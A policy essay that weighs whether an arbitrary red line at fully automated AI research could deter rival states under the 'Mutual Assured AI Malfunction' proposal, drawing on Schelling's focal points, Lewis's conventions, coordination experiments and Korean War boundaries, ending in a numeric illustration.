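# Focal points and conventional red lines: can an arbitrary threshold for automated AI research deter?

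## The objection that automated AI research has no natural line

A red line for automated AI research is a proposed limit on how far a state may let AI systems take over designing their successors. Rival states would threaten to act against any project that crossed it. Strategists brought the idea into AI policy in 2025 from the study of deterrence, which grew up around nuclear weapons. Critics soon objected that AI systems take over research gradually, so the levels of automation just above and below any line would be nearly the same, and a government is unlikely to risk a war over so small a difference.

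Deterrence means discouraging an action by making the other side expect punishment or failure if it goes ahead. The deterring state has to tell its rival which action it wants to prevent, and it does so with a red line, a limit whose crossing should bring a response. A bright line is a limit so simple that observers agree whether anyone has crossed it. Many red lines are not bright, and some governments deliberately leave unclear what would bring a response, a practice strategists call strategic ambiguity.

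Blurred lines encourage salami tactics, in which a rival advances in steps that are each too small to justify a response. A state that wants a disputed reef might send fishing boats, then a coastguard ship, then a work crew with cement. No single step is worth a war, but together they give the state control of the reef.

### Sabotage and its trigger

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that if one state tried to build superintelligence alone, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every kind of intellectual work, rival great powers would sabotage the project before it finished, because sole possession might let that state dominate all the others. They called this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM),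 after the Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD) of nuclear strategy. The sabotage could escalate from covert tampering to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to hostilities that extend beyond AI.

A threat of sabotage needs a trigger. In a post on X, Hendrycks gave the example of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, which means developing their successors without human researchers. He and his co-authors also call this an intelligence recursion. David Abecassis quotes the post in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an early critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

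Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explained why they would draw the line at recursion. A country that reached it could multiply its research effort and turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. Human oversight would also be at its weakest, so losing control of the result would endanger allies as well as enemies. Hendrycks had added a practical reason in his post, that a recursion "would likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage".

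### Why the critics see no line to draw

Abecassis drew up seven conditions that a deterrent must meet to work, three of which concern the red line. The other side must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The other four concern the threat and its target. The deterring state must have credible means and a credible will to act, the threatened harm must outweigh the other side's expected gain, and the other side must respond to costs and benefits.

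In his view, fully automated AI research does badly on this list. It comes so late that a permitted activity, such as AI systems writing software on their own, is already very close to a decisive weapon. A recursion might also run too fast for rivals to notice and react. Rivals also have no obvious moment to object beforehand, because the speedup that the best models give to AI researchers "will increase smoothly over time". A state can use salami tactics, advancing in small steps without ever clearly crossing the line.

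Drawing the line one stage earlier, at the development of models capable of such research, does not solve the problem. Developers improve many of a model's abilities at once, so a model built to program well will probably be good at AI research too, and they cannot predict how good. They can also extend a model's abilities after its main training. Abecassis would therefore put the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. But computing power also grows by degrees, so a limit on it would be just as arbitrary as a limit on research automation. Its advantage is that a rival could see when it was crossed.

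The same month, Wildeford and Delaney made the point in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* by contrasting AI with nuclear war. A missile launch is a clear event that the target can see coming, and AI development has no equivalent. They asked at what level China would object if the United States edged towards superintelligence. Of the seven features they listed that make MAD stable, they judged four absent in AI (a clear line, visibility, attribution, and a shared understanding of the whole arrangement) and the other three doubtful. They added in a footnote that for countries outside the official nuclear powers, the red line is building the weapon rather than launching it, and they consider that line clear and visible too.

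Hendrycks and Khoja reject the comparison with MAD because MAD rests on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM is closer to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme before it yields a weapon. That distinction is fair, but it does not settle where to draw the line. Unlike an attack, a programme unfolds gradually, so a state that means to stop one still has to choose the point at which to act.

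Delaney returned to the question in a later review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He observed that recursive self-improvement is the usual candidate for a red line, but "even this is quite fuzzy and continuous". The United States could slowly add computing capacity and enlarge its training runs without ever making a jump that prompted China to intervene. Delaney listed this objection with other reasons to doubt that China would act, such as fear of escalation. He still estimated that, if China expected an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, there was about a 60 per cent chance that it would set American AI back by six months or more.

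Many AI researchers expect the gradual path that the critics describe. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described much the same sequence: tools that speed up programming, then systems that handle pieces of research under human direction, then systems that run whole research cycles alone. The sample is small (25 of the 182 people invited), and the researchers' expectations may prove wrong.

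By contrast, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) treats the arrival of AI agents with strong autonomous research abilities as "a natural deadline" for having safety and governance measures ready. But a deadline for preparation can be much rougher than a trigger for sabotage, because a government loses little by preparing a few months early, whereas striking a data centre a few months early may start a needless war.

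### Vague, arbitrary or unobservable

Critics tend to conflate three complaints. A line may be vague, so that observers who know all the facts still disagree about whether a state has crossed it. It may be arbitrary, meaning that everyone knows where it is but nothing distinguishes that point from its neighbours. Or it may be unobservable, so that rivals cannot find out whether anyone has crossed it. A line can have any one of these faults without the other two. The arbitrariness objection is that a line at one point of a continuous process cannot deter because the neighbouring points are so similar.

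American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. This line is vague because nobody can say how much destruction is enough. But it is not arbitrary, since the harm is what the United States wants to prevent, and a national blackout would be hard to miss, even if tracing the attacker took longer.

A coastal state may claim a territorial sea of up to twelve nautical miles. That maximum is arbitrary, since the water at eleven miles is no different from the water at thirteen, and many states once kept to a limit of three. But a ship's officer can tell whether the ship is inside a state's limit, and so can a coastguard with radar.

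Suppose two nuclear powers agreed to keep no warheads. Zero is a precise number, and going from none to one is a real change in kind. But a warhead is small enough to hide, so neither government could be sure that the other had not kept a few.

A line at fully automated AI research is open to all three complaints. "Fully" is vague, since it doesn't settle whether a laboratory has crossed the line when one person there approves every machine proposal unread. Even with that settled, critics can ask why losing the last human researcher should matter more than losing the one before. The work is also hard to observe because it happens inside company data centres. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected the laboratories to keep research-capable models internal, and only a fifth expected public release. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability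 Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that MAIM depends on states watching one another's progress, and that doing so reliably is harder than MAIM's proponents allow. Abecassis adds that the reasoning in *Superintelligence Strategy* is circular. It treats the threat of sabotage as leverage for winning inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to tell when to carry out the threat.

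Replacing "fully automated" with a score on a particular test removes the vagueness but makes the red line more arbitrary. A forecasting researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it stands for.

None of Abecassis's seven conditions requires a line to be natural. A vague line fails his condition on clear communication and an unobservable one fails his condition on monitoring, but an arbitrary line can meet both. If arbitrariness weakens deterrence, it does so through the condition on will. A government may hesitate to act at a point it cannot defend as special, and a rival who foresees this will keep advancing in small steps. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, similarly find it hard to imagine the United States or China going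 to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from "ostensibly harmless activity". They think states would be readier to run that risk if the rival's AI systems were evidently in an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which each generation of AI builds a better one.

One reply to the critics draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on focal points, the options that each party expects the other to expect because something makes them stand out. On this view a red line works because both sides recognise it, so it need not mark a natural boundary, which directly answers the charge of arbitrariness. The reply also helps somewhat with vagueness, since the options that stand out tend to be simple. It does not answer the charge of unobservability, because two governments may agree on where the line is and still be unable to see what happens in each other's data centres.

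### The reply from ambiguity

Hendrycks and Khoja answered differently in September 2025. They denied that MAIM lacks a line, arguing that disruption would plainly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were engineering the next generation on their own. They also disputed the speed that worried Abecassis, citing projections that a recursion would need months or years to produce superintelligence. But they put more weight on the argument that deterrence works by shaping a rival's sense of risk, and that ambiguity and continuing communication can do this as well as precise lines fixed in advance.

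Hendrycks and Khoja give two examples of inexact lines that still constrain behaviour. No one has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the threat that protects it has no exact threshold, and courts apply words like "reasonable" every day. But they think a threat to respond to "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board) would be too vague to guide anyone. A somewhat ambiguous line is a starting point that talks between governments can make clearer. If talks fail, the rival will learn from the first mild acts of sabotage that it has gone too far.

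Delaney gives both arguments as counterpoints to his own objection and adds an example from Europe. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it were sure that nothing would happen.

These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. The grid may have survived because no capable state had a reason to attack it. Delaney's case shows, at most, that ambiguity discourages large steps, and salami tactics consist of small ones. The courtroom comparison is limited because rival states have no judge to decide afterwards what "reasonable" meant and bind both parties to that decision.

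Early sabotage is also a poor signal when it is secret. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly, and both sides continued at a slower pace. He admits that the sample is limited. A signal also works only if its recipients know what it refers to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that MAIM can work only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and that there is always "someone who doesn't get the word".

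Arguments close to both replies appeared again in 2026. Field and colleagues found that their interviewees disagreed about red lines for autonomous research, though the question concerned limits that developers or governments would enforce and did not mention sabotage between rival states. Several preferred reporting duties to fixed thresholds, and one thought that any threshold set early would look "pretty silly" in hindsight. A former laboratory researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which is close to defending a crude bright line. In September 2026, Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* borrowed Schelling's image of two enemies in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, but each can raise the risk of an accident. The image fits the argument from ambiguity, because the fear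 comes from not knowing what will start the fire.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept some blur in the line and expect a rival who is unsure where it lies to keep well back. A defender of focal points instead wants a sharp line, concedes that it could have been drawn elsewhere, and holds that shared recognition gives it force. A rival using salami tactics can always claim that its latest step fell short of a blurred line. A sharp line removes that excuse, but it also lets the rival know exactly how far it may go, and it works only if both governments pick out the same point.

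## How people settle on the same arbitrary point

Two drivers meet on a narrow road in a country without traffic laws. They can pass equally safely if both keep left or both keep right, so each has to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is guessing too. Economists call this a coordination problem. Two governments face a version of it when they need to recognise the same red line among many possible ones.

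### Two stable outcomes

The drivers have no reason to quarrel over which side they use, but rivals usually care which point they settle on. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) gave an informal sample of people a game in which two players, A and B, each choose heads or tails without talking. They win money only if they match, but one would rather match on heads and the other on tails.

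| | B chooses heads | B chooses tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses heads** | A wins $3, B wins $2 | Nobody wins anything |
| **A chooses tails** | Nobody wins anything | A wins $2, B wins $3 |

If A and B each expect the other to choose heads, each does best to choose heads, because choosing tails would win nothing. Both choosing heads is therefore stable, since neither player gains by switching alone. Both choosing tails is stable for the same reason.

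Game theorists call each of these outcomes a Nash equilibrium. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) gives the usual justification for the concept. Players could not all believe a prediction that is not an equilibrium, because at least one would have a reason to do something else. So when a game has a single equilibrium, it is the only prediction that everyone can share. When a game has two, the argument rules out the mismatches but leaves both matches possible.

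The game also has a third equilibrium, in which both players choose at random, with A picking heads three times in five and B two times in five. Heads and tails then pay A the same on average ($3 × 2/5 = $2 × 3/5 = $1.20), and the same holds for B, so neither has a reason to change. But they match only 12 times in 25. They would average slightly more, $1.25 each, if both tossed fair coins, and matching on either heads or tails would give each of them at least $2.

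The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to find a rule that would pick out one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. In the game above, the two matches are mirror images, so a rule that ignores the words "heads" and "tails" and which player is which cannot single out either one. According to Myerson, Schelling responded that any theorist's selection rule would enforce itself once everybody accepted it. The rule would work because people expected one another to follow it, and a quite different rule could have worked in the same way.

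### Prominence, uniqueness and precedent

Schelling looked for the answer in details that the payoffs leave out. Suppose a husband and wife lose each other in a department store without a plan for where to meet. Guessing where she would like to go doesn't help him, because she will go wherever she expects him to go, which depends on where he expects her to go. They need a focal point, a place that stands out, such as the store's only lost-and-found desk. The quality that makes a point stand out is called salience, or prominence.

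Schelling first tried puzzles in which everyone wanted the same thing. When he told people to match a partner by naming heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. Of 41 people who had to circle the same number in a row of six, 37 circled one of the first three (7, 100 and 13). On a grid of sixteen squares, 24 of 41 ticked the one at the upper left. More than half of those who had to meet a stranger in New York City, without having agreed on a place, chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose noon. Schelling noted that the choice of station may reflect where he found his respondents, in New Haven, Connecticut, since what stands out depends on who is choosing. He also thought that most people lost on a circular plain would walk to its centre, but that only mathematicians would expect to meet at the centre of gravity of an irregular one.

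Schelling's experiments with maps suggest that when people try to meet without communicating, a landmark's uniqueness can matter more than how striking it is. On a map with one house and many crossroads, eleven people chose the house and would all have met, while the other four each chose a different crossroads. On a map with many houses and one crossroads, most people chose the crossroads. A house may be more noticeable than a crossroads, but with three similar houses a person has only one chance in three of picking the right one.

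Past agreements also make certain points prominent. Schelling observed that one strike settlement often sets the pattern for the next, even where the circumstances differ. Several Middle Eastern oil-royalty agreements settled on an equal split within a few years of the Second World War. Simple formulas are prominent too. Governments could have chosen from many formulas for national contributions to UNRRA, the United Nations relief agency of the 1940s, but they settled on a flat 1 per cent of national product. Schelling admits that the United States also preferred this formula, so the example reflects American influence as well as the appeal of round numbers.

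Two people may both notice a clue and still fail to use it. Suppose the department store has a sign directing separated customers to the information booth, and the husband and wife have each read it. If she isn't sure that he noticed it, she may look for him elsewhere. If he doubts that she knows he noticed it, he may expect her to look elsewhere and go after her. The sign is most useful when its content is common knowledge, meaning that each of them knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. People rarely reason through more than a few of these steps, but they get the same effect when they read the sign together or when it hangs where nobody could miss it.

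### When the players want different points

In the game with unequal prizes, 16 of 22 As and 15 of 22 Bs chose heads, although heads gave B the smaller prize. Pairing every A with every B produces a match 58 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for coin tosses. This is a modest gain, though Schelling thought the players had done substantially better than chance. The same calculation gives about 75 per cent for the version in which everyone wanted the same thing. Even in Schelling's small sample, a difference of a dollar seems to have made heads less effective as a focal point.

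His other games with conflicting interests follow the same plan. Each has one answer that stands out, and that answer usually favours one side.

| What the players had to agree on | Answer that stood out | Players it favoured who chose it | Other players who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads or tails, for $3 and $2 | Heads | 16 of 22 | 15 of 22 |
| Which of two sheets should carry an X, for $3 and $2 | The sheet that already had it | 18 of 22 | 14 of 19 |
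| One of five letters, after one player had proposed R | R | 5 of 8 | 8 of 9 |
| How to share a $25 tax on incomes of $100 and $150 | $10 and $15, in proportion to income | 7 of 10 | 5 of 6 |
| How much of a lost $16 the finder should keep | $5, as a mediator had suggested | 8 of 8 | 7 of 7 |

In the letter game each player had a private list of prizes. The letter R was worth $5 to the player who proposed it and $2 to the partner, who could have won $5 with a different letter. After the proposal the organiser forbade any further talk, so the partners could not make a counter-offer, and all but one of them wrote R. The proposers were, if anything, less sure of R than their partners were. In the lost-money game the mediator told each side separately that a split of two to one seemed reasonable, "perhaps rounded off to $11 and $5". He left without hearing a reply, and both sides always adopted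 the rounded figures.

When nothing favours either side, people usually settle on an equal split. Schelling asked 40 people to each claim a share of $100, with both they and a partner getting nothing if their two claims totalled more than $100. Thirty-six claimed $50, one claimed $49 and another claimed $49.99.

In the game closest to international politics, two commanders on the same map each ordered troops to take up a line. If the lines overlapped or left a gap, the armies would fight. On one side 14 of 22 players drew their line exactly along the river, and on the other side 14 of 21 did. The remaining 15 players drew 14 different lines. Of the 56 ways of pairing these players across the two sides, only one would have avoided a clash. A road could also have served as a boundary, but the map showed several roads and only one river.

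The tax question shows how easily extra information can remove a focal point. The sum to divide was $25, and without other information people would probably have split it equally. Mentioning the two incomes was enough to make most players divide it in proportion to income. They did not choose a graduated tax, though many people would think it fairer, because no particular graduation stands out. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most players on both incomes chose an equal split. Each new fact offered another basis for dividing the tax, so no single basis was obvious. Schelling saw that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome could exploit this by raising more considerations until no outcome is obvious.

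Schelling argued that people who can talk, such as negotiators, still face part of the problem of settling on the same point. Most negotiations have a range of deals that both sides would accept rather than walk away. Each side therefore knows that the other could be pushed a little further, and knows that the other thinks the same of it. The bargaining ends only at a point from which neither expects the other to retreat. Schelling thought such a point has to differ in kind from its neighbours. A party that falls back from 60 per cent to 50 per cent can stop there, but one that falls back to 49 per cent will seem to be sliding. The reason for stopping at a focal point may be weak, he wrote, but a negotiator can at least defend it by asking "If not here, where?"

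### Convention

Once a focal point has solved a problem, people remember it, and the memory is itself a clue the next time. The philosopher David Lewis built on Schelling's work in *Convention* (1969) to explain how such habits last without anyone enforcing them. He was thinking of situations that recur, such as cars meeting on a road. In his definition, a regularity in the way a population behaves in such a situation is a convention if the following things are true, and are common knowledge in that population:

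1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has approximately the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that all but one at most already do.
5. There is an alternative regularity, incompatible with the first, that everyone would prefer everyone to follow if all but one at most were following it.

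The fifth condition makes arbitrariness part of the definition. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would have served as well, whereas eating has no such alternative. Lewis doesn't require the alternative to be exactly as good, only that people would keep to it if it were the established practice. Critics who complain that a red line could have been drawn elsewhere are therefore describing a feature of every convention, including those people follow without thinking about it.

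The third condition gives less support to red lines, because Lewis's conventions exist among people whose interests largely coincide. Motorists easily meet this condition, but the players in the heads-or-tails game meet it only partly, since both want to match but each prefers a different match. Schelling made the stronger claim that focal points can also help rivals coordinate, and the laboratory evidence mainly concerns that claim.

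Expectations can also keep a population in a practice that nobody likes. Myerson imagines two islands where people meet in pairs and can be friendly or aggressive. Two friendly people get 50 each, two aggressive people get 20 each, and someone who is friendly to an aggressor gets nothing while the aggressor gets 40. On one island everybody expects friendliness, and on the other everybody expects aggression. Someone on the second island who is friendly gets nothing instead of 20 and changes nothing. The islanders would have to change their expectations together, which Myerson thinks usually takes a leader they all recognise.

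### What laboratory tests have found

Schelling called his own sample unscientific. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, ran a proper experimental test of coordination games. Researchers have since adopted their measure of success, the expected coordination rate, which is the probability that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, reviewed the many experiments that followed and concluded that players find focal points easily when every way of matching pays everyone the same.

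Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich found in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008) that slightly unequal prizes made people less likely to coordinate. They asked people to imagine that they and a University of Chicago student would each go to one of two Chicago skyscrapers and win money if they chose the same one. With equal prizes, 90 per cent of 60 people chose the Sears Tower, which gives an expected coordination rate of 82 per cent. In another version, one skyscraper paid a player $100 and the other paid $101, and the partner's payoffs were reversed. In that version, 60 per cent of 99 people chose the Sears Tower. If both sides chose it at that rate, they would match about 52 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from random choice.

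Imaginary prizes are weak evidence, but other games support the same conclusion. In one, players chose between options called X and Y. When both options paid $5, 76 per cent picked X, and the expected coordination rate was 64 per cent. The experimenters then raised one prize for each player, so that one player earned more if both picked X and the other earned more if both picked Y. The coordination rate fell to 38 per cent, worse than chance, when the larger prize was $5.10. It was 46 per cent at $6 and 47 per cent at $10.

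Oddly, a ten-cent difference between the prizes reduced coordination more than a five-dollar difference did. Crawford and colleagues explain this with level-k theory, in which people think only a few steps ahead. It starts from an imagined naive player, who leans towards whichever option pays him more and attends to labels only when the pay is equal. Suppose he picks his favourite with probability *p*, a little above one half. Call the smaller prize *S* and the larger *L*. A player who thinks one step further, and expects to meet the naive player, earns *pS* on average by giving way and (1 − *p*)*L* by insisting. Giving way pays more when *p* exceeds *L*/(*L* + *S*). That threshold is about 0.505 when the prizes are $5 and $5.10, 0.545 when they are $5 and $6, and 0.667 when they are $5 and $10.

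If *p* is 0.53, the one-step players give way when the difference is ten cents and insist when it is a dollar or more. In the experiment, players who stood to earn ten cents more than their partners from X did choose it less often than their partners, and with larger differences most players on both sides chose the option that paid them more. Two players fail to coordinate if both give way or both insist. The label X doesn't affect these choices, because in this theory people consider labels only when the pay is equal.

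That last step goes too far, as an experiment by Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui (2013) shows. Two players bargained over two discs worth different sums, shown on a grid with a base for each player. Each player secretly claimed discs, and if both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. In one layout each disc lay near one player's base, which suggests the rule "take the one closer to you". In the other layout the discs' positions favoured neither player. The table gives the percentage of the available money that players could expect to win.

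| Value of the two discs | A disc near each base | Neutral layout |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4 | 46.7 |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8 | 48.6 |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4 | 45.7 |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9 | 35.0 |

Closeness added about 38 points when the discs were equally valuable, 16 when one was worth slightly more, 6 when the gap was wide, and 2 when one was worth ten times the other. The last increase was too small to distinguish from chance. So focal points still work under some conflict of interest, more than the skyscraper results suggest, but they work best when the parties care little about which point they settle on.

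In the earlier games with unequal prizes, one player got less than the other and the players also wanted different outcomes. Some of the same researchers later separated these two factors with a game in which one player got more whichever way they matched, so there was nothing to dispute. They called it the pizza night game, after a couple choosing between two pizza restaurants when only one of them likes pizza. Players matched less often than when the prizes were equal, but more often than when they wanted different outcomes. Disagreement over where to meet reduced matching more than inequality did.

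Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*, compared small, ordinary and large prizes. Larger prizes made players more likely to settle on the salient label when both stood to win the same amount, but had no effect when their prizes differed. The experimenters multiplied every payoff by the same factor, so the amount in dispute grew in proportion to the benefit of agreeing. Players who failed to match got nothing from that game, and none of these experiments imposed a heavy loss for failing.

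Laboratory experiments may not settle the matter, partly because they use weak cues, such as the letter X, which few people care much about. Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, tested whether a more conspicuous cue would work better. Players saw a pie with one red slice and the rest white, and both won money if they chose the same slice. One of the white slices paid the second player more than the red slice did. With only two slices, the experimenters largely reproduced the earlier failure to coordinate. They then used pies with three, seven and eleven slices, which made the red slice stand out more and more.

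With equal prizes, the expected coordination rate rose from 58 per cent for two slices to 85 per cent for eleven. In the games with conflict, it rose from about 50 per cent to between 57 and 61 per cent. A sharper cue helped rivals, but much less than it helped partners. The benefit disappeared in most games where one outcome was more equal than the other or paid more in total.

The results were more encouraging in a second version of the experiment, in which 98 people each saw all four kinds of pie in random order. Even on the two-slice pies, 66 to 85 per cent chose red in the games with conflict, compared with 53 to 55 per cent in the first version. Rojo Arjona and colleagues think that players learned how to use the red slice on the easy pies and then applied this to the hard ones. They also suspect that seeing the pies change made the red slice more noticeable. If the first explanation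 is right, practice on easy cases can give a focal point some of the strength it lacks when strangers meet only once.

### When a biased point still wins

Schelling thought that a focal point could prevail even if it was unfair. He wrote that "beggars cannot be choosers" about the source of their signal or its attractiveness. He imagined a game in which one player proposes the letter R and the organiser then swaps the two lists of prizes, so that R now pays its proposer $2 and the partner $5. The proposer might regret having spoken, but would still do best to write R, because nothing draws the partner's attention to any other letter.

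A player can gain by being the only one able to speak. Schelling imagined two parachutists who have landed some distance apart and need to meet. One announces by radio that his transmitter works but his receiver does not, and that he will wait where he is. The other has to do all the walking, because no counter-offer can reach the first.

Isoni and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment in which Russell Cooper and colleagues had people play a similar game. Two players could match in two ways. One gave the first player 600 points and the second 200, and the other reversed those payoffs. In the plain version, both players chose the outcome that favoured the first player only 19 per cent of the time. This rose to 62 per cent when the first player moved first, even though the second player could not see the move. It rose to 96 per cent when the first player could send a message beforehand, though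 the message was not binding. The players' interests conflicted much more sharply than in the skyscraper game, yet one player's message nearly eliminated failures to match. If both players could have sent messages, they might have announced different choices.

Schelling's argument also assumes that no other point competes for people's attention, but often one does. In a 1992 experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, pairs of players held four aces between them, worth £10 together and nothing separately, and had to divide the money. A player with three of the aces could have used this to justify asking for £7.50. Only 12 per cent did, while 52 per cent asked for £5, because the equal split stood out more than the three-to-one split. In Rojo Arjona and colleagues' pie game, too, most players passed over the red slice when a white one paid both of them more. On the two-slice pie, 96 per cent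 chose the better-paying white slice. On the eleven-slice pie only 73 per cent did, and the expected coordination rate fell from 93 to 59 per cent. The more conspicuous cue had drawn some players away from an outcome that everyone would have preferred.

Communication makes more alternatives available. When Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui let players bargain over the discs for 90 seconds, with each player's claims visible on both screens, most pairs first made sure they left no money unclaimed, then looked for the most equal division. Position affected who got the larger share only when several divisions were equally good on both counts. Schelling had conceded that a focal point would have less force when people could communicate, but he still expected it to influence the bargain. In this experiment it did so only by breaking ties.

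## Why an arbitrary line can deter

A couple who lose each other in a department store both want to meet, so a sign on the wall can be enough to bring them together. A state facing an advancing rival wants it to stop, and the rival wants to go on, but neither wants a war. The rival would rather stop than start one, and the defender would rather give some ground than fight over every step. Both therefore gain from knowing where the defender will fight, even though they would choose different places.

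Schelling explained this with the map game in which most commanders drew their lines along a river. Troops who have fallen back to the river "will expect to be expected to make a stand". If they give it up, nothing behind it looks like a place where they would stop and fight, so their opponents will expect them to keep retreating. The river also suits the attackers, who can push the defenders back to it without seeming to demand an endless retreat.

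Once a rival has done what a deterrent threat was meant to prevent, carrying out the threat usually does the threatener more harm than good. A rival who understands this will look for any excuse the threatener could use not to act. Schelling advised leaving as little room for judgement as possible, which may mean attaching the threat to something arbitrary. The act that triggers the threat has to be visible, even if it does no harm in itself. For example, a government that wants to prevent shootings may have to punish people for carrying guns.

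### Limits in Korea and the Formosa Strait

Schelling concluded that when opponents cannot negotiate freely, the limits they settle on must differ in kind from the alternatives and "cannot simply be a matter of degree". Each side has to show its proposed limit through its actions, and the other has to recognise it. During the French war in Indochina, the United States gave the French equipment but sent no troops, a limit anyone could see. If it had sent a few ground troops, nobody could have told how many more would follow.

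Schelling's main example was the Korean War, which began in June 1950 when North Korea invaded the South. American forces defended the South, and China joined the North that autumn. The sea surrounds the peninsula on three sides, and the Yalu River forms most of the border with China. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints long passages from Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, which calls the Yalu "doubly distinctive" because it is both a river and a national boundary.

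In the Korean War, American aircraft did not bomb beyond the Yalu, and the United States used no nuclear weapons. The communist side did not bomb the vital South Korean port of Pusan or the American bases in Japan, and it attacked American ships only from the shore. Within these limits both armies fought as hard as they could. Some of the restraint may have been inability. If the communist side could not have bombed Pusan effectively, it gave up little by leaving the port alone.

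The 38th parallel, the line of latitude that divided North Korea from South Korea, had no such basis in geography. In August 1945, as Japan was surrendering, American officials had to propose which Allied army would accept the surrender in each part of Korea. Late one night they sent two colonels, Dean Rusk and Charles Bonesteel, to find a dividing line. According to an account Rusk wrote in 1950, published with the U.S. State Department's *Draft Memorandum to the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, they chose the parallel because it put the capital, Seoul, in the American zone. American forces could not realistically have got that far north if the Soviet Union had objected, and Rusk was somewhat surprised when the Soviets accepted the line.

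According to National Geographic, the nearest American troops were 600 miles away on Okinawa, and Rusk knew that the 38th parallel "made no sense economically or geographically". Rusk was writing from memory, and planners may have discussed the line before that night, but nobody claims the line was a natural division of the country.

A little over five years after the 38th parallel became the dividing line in Korea, China threatened war over it. On 3 October 1950, with American forces advancing north, China's premier Zhou Enlai summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar. The Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950) records his warning that China would take charge of the matter if American soldiers crossed the parallel. Two days later the acting Secretary of State, James Webb (1950), sent American embassies a report of the conversation in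 *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*. The report added that China would not act if only South Koreans crossed. Zhou's threat therefore relied on two differences in kind, which side of the parallel the soldiers were on and their nationality.

The Americans crossed anyway. Korean War Online's *Korean Service* estimates that about 80,000 Chinese troops then entered Korea between 14 October and 1 November. More than two-thirds had been in Manchuria, near the border, since July.

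This episode is weak evidence that arbitrary lines deter, since the parallel had failed to stop first North Korea and then the United States. China also may not have gone to war over the line itself. In the passages that Isegoria reprints, Schelling attributed China's entry mainly to the military need to keep the Americans from conquering all of Korea, and he saw no particular incident that triggered it. Zhou's warning suggests that there was one, but the early troop movements fit Schelling's reading. Both explanations could be right, because the parallel could have mattered to Zhou for what an American army might do after crossing it.

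Schelling's other geographical example is the Formosa Strait, between mainland China and Formosa, now usually called Taiwan. The Chinese Nationalists held the island after losing the mainland to the Communists in 1949. Schelling granted that water makes an attack harder, but thought the strait also worked as a boundary because an island is a single unit. If the Nationalists had surrendered part of the island or kept part of the mainland, the line would have been unstable, because movement on land is a matter of degree. An attack across the water would plainly end the arrangement.

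The Nationalists did keep a few small islands close to the mainland, including Quemoy, which Communist artillery shelled heavily in 1954 and 1958. Schelling cited the ambiguity of American commitments on Quemoy as a possible example of a loophole that weakens a threat. The conflict arose where the line departed from the obvious one, which supports his argument. But the main strait was also much harder to attack across, so this case doesn't show how much of the restraint there was due to the conspicuous boundary and how much to the hundred miles of sea.

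### A worked example

Critics of a red line for AI research say a government will not risk a war over one more small step. With the following illustrative numbers, a government could have good reason to take that risk.

Suppose that a rival's activity can run from 0 to 100 and that the deterring state loses 0.5 for each point. The state can respond and halt the rival at its current level, but it loses 10 by doing so. If it judges each one-point step separately, it will never respond, because it would lose 10 to prevent a loss of 0.5. The rival will then go all the way to 100, and the state will have lost 50, five times the loss from a single response.

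Now suppose both sides recognise a line at some point *L*, and both would treat tolerance of a crossing there as permission to go on to 100. A side that lets its rival cross then loses 0.5 × (100 − *L*).

| Line at | Cost of tolerating a crossing | Cost of responding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 10 | Respond |
| 60 | 20 | 10 | Respond |
| 80 | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| 90 | 5 | 10 | Tolerate |

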